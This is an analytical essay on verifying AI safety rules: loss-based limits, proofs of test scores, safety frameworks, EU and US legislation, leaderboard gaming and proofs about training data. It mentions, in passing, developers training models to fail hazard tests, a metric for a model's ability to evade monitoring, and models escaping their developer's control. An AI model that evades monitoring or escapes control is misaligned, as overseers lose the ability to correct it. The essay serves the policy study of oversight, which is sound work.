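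Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because models soon reach the top of any test, while loss has remained a consistent measure for years. Cornelißen notes that Pachocki also concedes that loss doesn't show what a model can do and that nobody knows how low it can go. Suppose 0.60 of the loss on some text comes from unpredictability that no model could remove. Lowering the loss from 0.80 to 0.70 would then halve the avoidable error. If the unpredictable part were 0.20, the same step would remove a sixth of the avoidable error. Limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore allow very different jumps in ability.

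Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It offers two principles: there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques and human abilities grow. The essay points to perplexity as a measure, but neither principle contains a number or a means of enforcement, and The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in the essay. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying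 there are no limits". That goes too far, since a limit that moves can still constrain developers. But OpenAI does not say who decides when the safeguards are sufficient.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but identifies three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

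Loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, tabulates:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
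| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A training loss floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that training loss is easy to manipulate. Developers normally want a low loss, but a floor would reward a high one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a laboratory could make its figure look worse with almost no harm to the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers possibly more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

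Existing models let us partly measure how much a floor on loss would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52 per cent of the pace, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. If the result carried over to the leading laboratories, which Ivanov calls far from given, a floor could at most halve the speed of progress. OpenAI's history suggests that the share of progress that continues at a fixed loss can be much higher. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As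 Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the gains in between therefore came after pretraining. Since GPT-5.3 the loss has been falling again.

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan's post also includes independent testers and evaluators embedded in the laboratories. Anthropic had already set out a plan for embedded evaluators in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators from several organisations would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, verify safety practices and report incidents. These additions would close the gap shown in the table but create new choices. The capability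 index is Anthropic's, so a rule built on it would depend on one company's selection and weighting of tests, much as OpenAI's figures depend on OpenAI's code.

### The choice of text

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the two companies' values are not directly comparable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports from Kaplan's post that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. The companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 2,400. A model that splits the file into 3,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, and one that splits it into 4,000 has a loss of 0.60. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would place Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of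 characters would remove this bias, and defenders of the proposal replied that this adjustment was easy. Davidmanheim's complaint was that other companies should not have to ask for it under a fair rule.

Agreeing on the text is harder than agreeing on the unit, and cryptography does not help with it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a zero-knowledge proof of exactly the kind a loss limit would need. The statement is

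v = 𝓛(f_θ(S))

where *θ* is the model's hidden weights, *f* the computation the model performs on the text S, 𝓛 the scoring rule, such as loss, and *v* the resulting value. An auditor first fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable values. The developer then publishes a commitment to the weights, and only afterwards does the auditor reveal S, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the text. The developer proves the value of *v*, and the auditor accepts if the proof is valid and *v* lies in the range. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters, proving took 131 seconds and checking less than half a second. Frontier models are far larger, and the method requires the auditor to know the model's architecture, which leading companies tend to keep secret.

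Suppose two laboratories sign an agreement that no model may have a loss below 0.80, but the agreement does not name a text. These invented figures use the same unit throughout:

| Text S | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A's private code | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| B's private code | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Text chosen by a regulator | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Laboratory A proves that its model has a loss of 0.82 on its own code, and B proves a loss of 0.81 on its own. Both proofs are sound, and both losses are above the 0.80 minimum. But B's model is better on every text, and its loss on the regulator's text is below 0.80. B passes only because its code is harder to predict. B would fail if the agreement named A's code, while both would pass if it named B's. Both would also pass on the regulator's text if the minimum were lowered to 0.75. Whoever chooses S and the minimum therefore decides who complies.

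A laboratory can gain from a limit based on training loss if its models predict the test text badly. A test made only of English-language code, for example, would leave more room for a company whose strength is in biology or in Chinese. Using a broader mixture of text reduces this problem. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the three correlated strongly and that the choice between them barely changed the result. Individual datasets did not always agree so closely, which is a reason to have an outside body assemble a broad mixture instead of adopting any one company's code.

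The auditor would also have to replace the text regularly, since a developer that has seen S could train its next model on it. If the new text were slightly easier to predict, the limit would become tighter even though the number stayed the same. The text also has to be long enough to measure the loss precisely. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.07, which is too large to distinguish a loss of 0.80 from one of 0.76. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 22,500 tokens, and more if the losses on neighbouring tokens are positively correlated.

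### Who a ceiling would favour

In pretraining, setting a minimum permitted loss near the current frontier would favour followers. If the minimum is 0.75, the leader's loss is 0.76 and a follower's is 0.80, all measured on the same text, the leader can lower its loss by 0.01 and the follower by 0.05. Unlike compliance costs, such a limit would constrain the leader first.

That advantage shrinks if the leaders have already passed the limit. Both companies' loss curves end with unreleased models, and Anthropic's November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report. An agreement would have to specify how to treat these models. If it exempted models that existed at signing, their owners could keep using models that nobody else was allowed to build. A leader could also keep improving its methods while its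 models stayed the same. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that limits on trained models let algorithmic progress accumulate, and a company with many unused methods would advance quickly once the limit was lifted.

A limit on training loss alone would favor laboratories that rely on reinforcement learning. Some of these are incumbents, which have an advantage because a newcomer would have to build or buy training environments like the thousands Anthropic has. Ivanov's results partly weaken this concern, because developers of open-weight models, who trail the leaders, were also making progress at a fixed loss.

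The companies' positions do not match these interests neatly. OpenAI proposed a limit on pretraining just when its own pretraining was advancing again, and the proposal gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Anthropic had reason to dislike a per-token limit, but the measures Kaplan wants to add would also cover reinforcement learning, including Anthropic's. Neither proposal is good evidence of capture. But both come from companies at the frontier, and Altman has suggested that discussion of perplexity could further the White House Accords, under which, he wrote, laboratories agreed to establish safety standards. If those laboratories settled the text and the number among themselves, followers would have no say in either, and the arrangement would also raise competition-law questions.

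Whether a limit entrenches the leaders depends most on the conditions for lifting it. Pachocki writes of "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, which could mean that one successful monitoring method, shared with everyone, would end the limit for all developers at once. Altman and Brockman ask for a demonstration that sufficient safeguards are in place, which could mean that each developer has to make its own case. Then the companies with the largest safety teams would probably pass first and gain a lead, while a follower with an equally capable model would have to wait because it lacked the staff to write a safety case. Publishing the monitoring method and having an outside body apply the same test to every applicant would remove much of that advantage.

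## Evaluation pass criteria

Training loss misses what a model learns after pretraining, so many safety rules test the finished model instead. Such a rule usually has the form "committed model M scores at most Y on test E, run by procedure P". As a predicate it reads

R(x, w) = 1 exactly when Com(M, r) = c and S(M, E, P) ≤ Y

where S is the score. The public input *x* holds the commitment *c*, the pass mark Y, the procedure P and the test E, or a commitment to E if the questions must stay secret. The witness *w* holds the model and the random number *r* used in the commitment. For a test of good behaviour, such as refusing to help a bomb-maker, the inequality points the other way.

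### What the rule has to fix

The rule needs a set of questions and a scoring method. A developer that has seen a test of dangerous chemistry could train its model to fail those questions and leave the rest of its chemistry knowledge intact, so the developer should commit to M before anyone reveals E, as with a loss limit. The scoring method matters because a model that averages 10 per cent across ten topics may score 60 per cent on one of them. It would then pass a 20 per cent limit on the average but fail the same limit on the worst topic.

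Procedure P covers the effort spent on drawing out the model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. Suppose a model solves each question with a probability of 10 per cent per attempt. If it gets one attempt, it scores about 10 per cent. If it gets ten and the best one counts, the expected score is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

The same model can pass or fail a 20 per cent limit depending on a number that most readers of the rule would not notice. Extra tools, better prompts and further training can also raise scores. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which fine-tuning can do cheaply. They also cite research in which question wording or test structure substantially changed the results,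 and one case in which scores varied noticeably over ten runs of the same test.

Because of that variation, the rule has to account for the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 22 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of passing, by luck, a 100-question test with a limit of 20 per cent. If the developer may run the test five times and prove only the run with the lowest score, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, and the proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the rule has to name the run that counts, and the verifier needs a record of every run.

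The rule must also specify who judges the answers, since a human panel and an AI grader may disagree. It must define Y as either a fixed number or the score of a comparison model. The choice of comparison can matter more than anything else in the predicate.

### Proving a test result

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues showed how to prove a model's test score without revealing its weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and runs the model on every test question. For each answer, it produces a short zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights gave that output for that input. A further step combines these proofs with a proof that the outputs add up to the claimed score. A customer can later ask for a proof that the model answering them has the same commitment as the tested model.

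South and colleagues worked with small models, from simple classifiers up to miniature language models. Proofs have since become much faster, but at the 131 seconds zkLLMPoT needed for a 13-billion-parameter model, a 500-question test would still take more than 18 hours to prove. Tests of AI agents would take far longer, because the prover has to cover every token the model generates, and an agent may generate tens of thousands for one task. The proof also doesn't cover the websites and programs the agent uses, unless someone signs their responses.

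Secure hardware requires less computation. *Attestable Audits* (2025), by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a protocol that lets a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other agree on the program that will run a test. The developer encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its questions. An isolated part of a server receives the keys only after attesting that it is running the agreed program. It then runs the test and signs a report containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program. The prototype tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's cloud. It was slow because it ran on ordinary processors, since the isolated environments on that service had no access to AI chips. Newer AI chips can run models in a protected mode. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured Nvidia's H100 in its confidential mode and found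 a slowdown below 7 per cent for most typical language-model queries.

Users of the prototype must trust both the chip maker and the cloud provider. Some of the most important safety criteria rest on trials in which biologists work with a model for weeks, and neither method can handle such a trial except by having the organisers sign the outcome.

### Developers' own criteria

Most of the pass criteria in use come from developers' safety frameworks, which are company policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both contain a threshold for helping non-experts build weapons:

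| | OpenAI, "High" capability | Anthropic, "CBRN-3" |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
| Weapons | Known biological and chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Degree of help | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly" helping to make or obtain, and deploy |
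| Comparison | Tools available in 2021 | In the 2025 trial below, the internet without the model |

Neither threshold is a predicate until somebody at each company turns "meaningful" and "significantly" into a test and a number. Anthropic published an example when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the added risk acceptable and that 5 would mean significant additional risk. The model's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards anyway because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

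Suppose a third group had used an older AI model and scored 55 per cent. Measured against that group, the new model's ratio would be only 1.15. A rule that compares each model with what is already on the market is therefore stricter for the first developer to reach a dangerous level than for those who follow. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this, but its framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one developer's conduct can loosen another's criterion.

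### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union makes these private frameworks part of its law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to meet the AI Act's duty to evaluate the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter define and justify their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, then send the framework to the Commission's AI Office. The Code sets requirements for procedure P, including state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could do. It leaves Y largely to the developer, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

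The Code normally requires independent external evaluators as well. A developer may do without them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For that, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no known differences that could foreseeably increase the risk. The condition on scores amounts to

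S(M, E, P) ≤ S(M₀, E, P)

with the reference model M₀ in place of a fixed number. M₀ must either have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The developer must also know M₀ well, including its architecture and safeguards. The Code assumes this knowledge for a developer's own models and for models whose parameters and other necessary information it can access.

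An established company can therefore compare its next small model with its own earlier models. An entrant with no earlier model cannot use a rival's closed model as M₀, even if its own is weaker on every benchmark, because it cannot inspect the rival's model. It could use an open-weight model if enough is known about it, or go through the full process once. This gives established companies an advantage, but a narrow one, because models that advance the frontier score higher than their predecessors and so get no relief. The Code also lets smaller firms ask the AI Office for help.

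Government institutes write tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running and scoring evaluations, and the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Paskov and colleagues argue for a task force of vetted independent researchers within the EU's institutions to keep evaluation standards up to date. They note that shared software that lets anyone run anyone else's tests could also ease the burden of compliance costs on smaller companies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Two American proposals would add legal force but differ on who controls the evaluators.

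### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the confidential text of Anthropic's draft federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if

The criterion covers a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

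This condition includes no test score and depends on a forecast, which no proof system can certify. Someone has to decide which test results show that a catastrophe is imminent. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to make that case to a federal district judge in Washington, who would decide.

Most of the evidence would come from independent evaluators who register with Commerce and periodically examine the companies and their models. The companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. According to TechSpot, the 72 hours would start when the assessment is complete, so an evaluator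 that took longer to finish could report the risk later.

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes its three tiers. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. "Large" developers, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. "Very large" developers, roughly five companies, must retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment.

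| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking | Over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion in property damage, or at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one incident |
| Who decides | A federal judge, on Commerce's petition | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days and then 90, with an expedited hearing |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a licence to serve the largest developers |
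| 72-hour duty | Evaluators report imminent risks | Developers report incidents, and the largest developers' evaluators refer imminent risks |

The two bills set nearly identical harm thresholds, both close to California's. Both would also leave Commerce as the only federal agency able to act against a model on these grounds. They don't differ much on payment either, since the FRONTIER Act has developers hire their own verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act adds licensing and an annual report by Congress's audit office on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

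Neither proposal clearly stops developers from setting their own pass mark. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, auditors with full access to records and staff would check whether large laboratories followed their safety plans. The laboratories would write those plans. A licensed auditor can check that a company meets its own criterion, but a company with a lenient one would still pass.

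### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who expects that without licensing standards, evaluators will compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The developer gains from an easy test, and the evaluator gains from being hired again. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, which leaves E, P and Y to the developer and the evaluator it chose. Paying the evaluator the same amount whatever the result of an audit would not solve this, because the result can still affect who gets the next contract.

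Critics also attacked the blocking procedure. Under it, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Besides replacing state laws, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

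Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, rejects the exercise as an AI company trying to write its own laws. When Anthropic called for mandatory testing in June, Axios (2026) predicted a different accusation in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied a few days after the leak, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft translated Anthropic's June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. Its harm thresholds came directly from California law, Cimino wrote, but it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Cimino also wrote that a power to halt models needs protection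 against abuse, though "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. In June the company had opposed overriding state law without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

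Cimino compared the court procedure with urgent cases in occupational safety. Mowshowitz replied that the official in such a case can obtain a temporary order without notifying the other side, and argued that a model that might cause irreversible harm should be taken down before the dispute is argued. He also conceded that officials could abuse such a power, and that the government's first, improvised use of it, against Anthropic's Fable 5, did lasting damage.

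Anthropic's position has since moved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for legislation with mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, and limits on the pace of development. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that on 7 December Amodei admitted that the company should not have packaged the October text as what looked like a complete bill, and that its clause on state laws was too broad. Amodei added that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and that states could be stricter.

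The October draft is good evidence that Anthropic, a leading developer, tried to write the conditions for its own oversight, and that those conditions suited it. It is not evidence of capture, because Congress has not adopted the text and public criticism led Anthropic to promise changes. The draft would also have been a poor way to entrench incumbents, because cheap, lenient audits, though bad for the public, help entrants as well as incumbents. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall on about five companies, so it does not obviously protect incumbents either.

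### Test arrangements that favour leaders

The clearest measurements of how testing arrangements can favour leading companies come from a public ranking with no legal force. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. It converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected comparisons themselves and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

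Singh and colleagues found that some providers could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck alone would inflate the best score by about two standard errors. With 3,000 votes per variant, one standard error is roughly 6 points, so luck would add around 13. The gain is larger when the variants really differ, and in the researchers' simulation, choosing among ten raised the best score by about 100 points. To check the noise, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052.

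Access to data was unequal too. Google received an estimated 19.2 per cent of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. The data consist of real users' prompts, which help a developer train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate against a fixed opponent on a related benchmark rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. That benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the gain may not fully carry over to votes by people.

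LMArena disputed much of this. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public for about a year, that any provider could submit models, and that a provider that submits fewer is not treated unfairly. It called the simulation unrealistic and objected to how the paper counted open models. It also argued that publishing scores for models nobody can use makes little sense. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had also tested private variants there.

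Equal permission to submit is a weak defence, though, because few entrants can afford to train 27 variants of a large model. LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect, since new votes on a released model gradually correct a lucky early score. A compliance test has no such correction if a single passing score is enough. Singh and colleagues recommended a public limit on private variants per provider and a ban on withdrawing scores after submission. A regulator could build both into procedure P by having the test hardware sign a record of every run, so that the proof covers the number of attempts as well as the score.

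## Permitted training data

Tests of a finished model cannot reveal whose work went into it, so some rules govern the training data directly. For a dataset of items d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, such a rule usually takes one of three forms:

| Rule | Predicate |
|---|---|
| Ban | No dᵢ is on the banned list B |
| Approval | Every dᵢ is on the approved list A |
| Licence | For every dᵢ the developer holds a licence ℓᵢ with V(dᵢ, ℓᵢ, u, t) = 1 |

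V checks that the licence covers this item for use *u* on date *t*. The use matters because a licence counts only if it applies to the operation in question, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. For example, a licence to print a photograph does not permit training on it.

Bans, approval rules and licence rules differ most over items that nobody has examined. A ban allows an old forum post by an unknown author because nobody has listed it, but an approval rule excludes it. A licence rule also excludes it unless the developer can find the author. A ban therefore requires those who object to identify the items, while the other two rules leave that work to the developer.

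The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone mine text that they can lawfully access, including for commercial purposes, unless the owner has opted out. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to respect these opt-outs, which site owners often express in a file called robots.txt, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) explains. Owners therefore decide which text is off limits, but their opt-outs work only if crawlers follow them. In its suit against the AI search company Perplexity, The New York Times alleges that one of the company's crawlers "generally ignores robots.txt rules", according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026).

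### Proving what a dataset contains

A developer can commit to a whole dataset with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. A hash function H turns any input into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same one. Suppose the dataset has four items, numbered 12, 35, 58 and 91. The developer computes

h₁ = H(12), h₂ = H(35), h₃ = H(58), h₄ = H(91)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

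root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and publishes only the root, which is the commitment. Changing any item would change the root.

To prove that 58 is in the dataset, the developer sends the verifier h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes H(58), combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks that the result equals the published root. Two fingerprints are enough for four items, and about 30 for a billion.

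Proving that 40 is absent is harder. Because the items are in ascending order, the developer can prove that 35 is second and 58 is third, which leaves no room for 40 between them. But *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) warns that this works only if whoever built the tree sorted it. A dishonest developer could build a tree in the order 35, 58, 91, 40, then appear to prove that 40 is absent by showing that 35 and 58 are neighbours, even though 40 is in fourth place.

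In a safer design, each item's fingerprint determines its place. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016), in *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees*, describe a tree with one place for every possible fingerprint, almost all of them empty. The developer proves that 40 is absent by showing that its place is empty, since 40 could not be stored anywhere else. They generated each such proof in under 4 milliseconds. At that speed, checking a dataset against a banned list of 500,000 books would take about half an hour.

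The regulator can instead build a sorted tree of the banned list. Sorting is then safe because the regulator has no reason to cheat, but the developer needs one proof for every item in its dataset instead of one for every banned book. Under an approval rule, the developer proves that each training item is in the regulator's tree of approved items. Under a licence rule, the rights holder signs a record of the item, the permitted use and the expiry date, and the developer proves that it holds a valid signature for each item.

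These proofs reveal some data unless the developer wraps them in a zero-knowledge proof. For example, the simple proof that 40 is absent discloses 35 and 58. Anyone with a copy of a published book can also compute its fingerprint and look for it, so the developer should mix a secret random number into each entry of the tree.

### What a valid proof can miss

Changing one comma in a book completely changes its fingerprint, so a developer could pass an exact check with a slightly altered copy. Near-copies also arise by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found many in The Pile, a public collection of training text, and attributed some of what models memorise to them. *FOLD* (2026) describes a system that finds near-copies by comparing overlapping sequences of words.

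A rule that used such a comparison would need a measure of similarity and a cut-off. A ten-word sentence contains six sequences of five consecutive words. If a copy changes only the fifth word, the two sentences share one of eleven distinct sequences, or 9 per cent. If it changes only the last word, they share five of seven, or 71 per cent. A cut-off of 50 per cent would catch the second copy and miss the first. Over a whole book these differences even out, but the choice of measure and cut-off still determines how much paraphrase, quotation or parody a developer may use.

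The proof also does not establish that whoever signed a licence owned the work. Similarly, Allen and colleagues point out that a trusted computer can guarantee which website a page came from but not that its content is correct. A site can host a pirated novel and sign it. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, commenters told the US Copyright Office that training datasets commonly include pirated works, and the Office found that people sometimes deliberately strip copyright information from datasets.

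Most importantly, a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another, so somebody has to verify that the tree matches the data used in the training run. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes proofs about how well a model generalises, assumes that the committed dataset is authentic. The zkLLMPoT proof described earlier also leaves this open, since Liang and colleagues certify how a model scores and not which data it was trained on.

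### Tying the data to the model

The most thorough approach is to prove every training step. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that does this for small image and recommendation models. The developer commits to the data and the final weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then choose any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof. In the copyright audit, the function checks that each training image is dissimilar to an owner's work. This audit cost $108 for 1,020 photographs of flowers, or about 10 cents an image. At that rate, auditing a billion items would cost about $100 million, excluding the proof of training.

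ZKPROV avoids that expense by not proving the training at all. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, have an authority, such as a hospital, sign the root of each approved dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model on the data and computes for each layer *j*

Bⱼ = ⟨ΔWⱼ, vⱼ⟩

where ΔWⱼ is the change in the layer's weights, vⱼ is a random-looking list of numbers derived from the signed record, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that the signature is genuine and that it calculated each Bⱼ correctly. The test used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 800 biomedical examples. The reported proving time was 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, though the paper's comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds.

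Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the approved data. Their security theorem rules out only proofs based on a record the authority never signed. Any change in the weights gives some value of Bⱼ, whatever caused it, so a developer that holds the hospital's signed record could fine-tune on pirated textbooks, calculate Bⱼ from the resulting weights, and pass. ZKPROV is fast because it doesn't prove that the weights came from training on the approved data, which is what a data rule most needs.

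*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the licence rule. Its method commits to the data's sources, licences and quotas, such as a maximum share from one source, and proves each fine-tuning step on the committed data. Proving a step takes 17 to 31 seconds, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Xia and colleagues found no model size reported for these results, which makes them hard to extrapolate. The proof does not cover how the public base model was trained, so a fully licensed fine-tuning run would pass even if the base model had learned from pirated books.

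A different method, published in September 2026, gives up mathematical certainty for speed. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a fingerprint of the data and weights at every training step in a signed chain, and replay a random sample of steps to check them. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. With 1 per cent of steps replayed, the chance of catching at least one of *k* dishonest steps is about

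1 − 0.99ᵏ

which is 63 per cent for 100 steps and over 99 per cent for 500. This is good protection against training on a pirated library. But one book can fit into a single step of a large run, and would then escape 99 times out of 100.

Liu and Sharma's system relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machine, which they assume the developer cannot forge or extract. The verifier also needs the starting weights and at least the final model, so the system cannot certify models that customers can reach only through an online service. A regulator that adopted it today could check developers who publish their weights, but not the leading laboratories that keep theirs secret.

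### Licence requirements

One argument for requiring licences is that authors can seldom find out whether a developer used their work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* cites a survey for the British government in which 22 per cent of artists reported that developers had used their work for AI training and 63 per cent were unsure. British law does not require developers to disclose the works they use. Disclosure is also incomplete elsewhere. In the survey tables of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 of 105 entries list only undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. A licence rule backed by a compliance proof would let developers keep their datasets secret and still assure authors that nobody had used their work without permission.

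Large companies already buy licences. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, which owns the newspaper, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters had reported that Google's agreement with the discussion site Reddit was worth about $60 million a year. In the compute threshold example, start-up C spends $60 million a year on all its research, so the Reddit licence would cost as much as its entire research budget. A flat price is also a smaller burden for a company with more customers, while a fee set as a share of revenue would not give larger companies that advantage.

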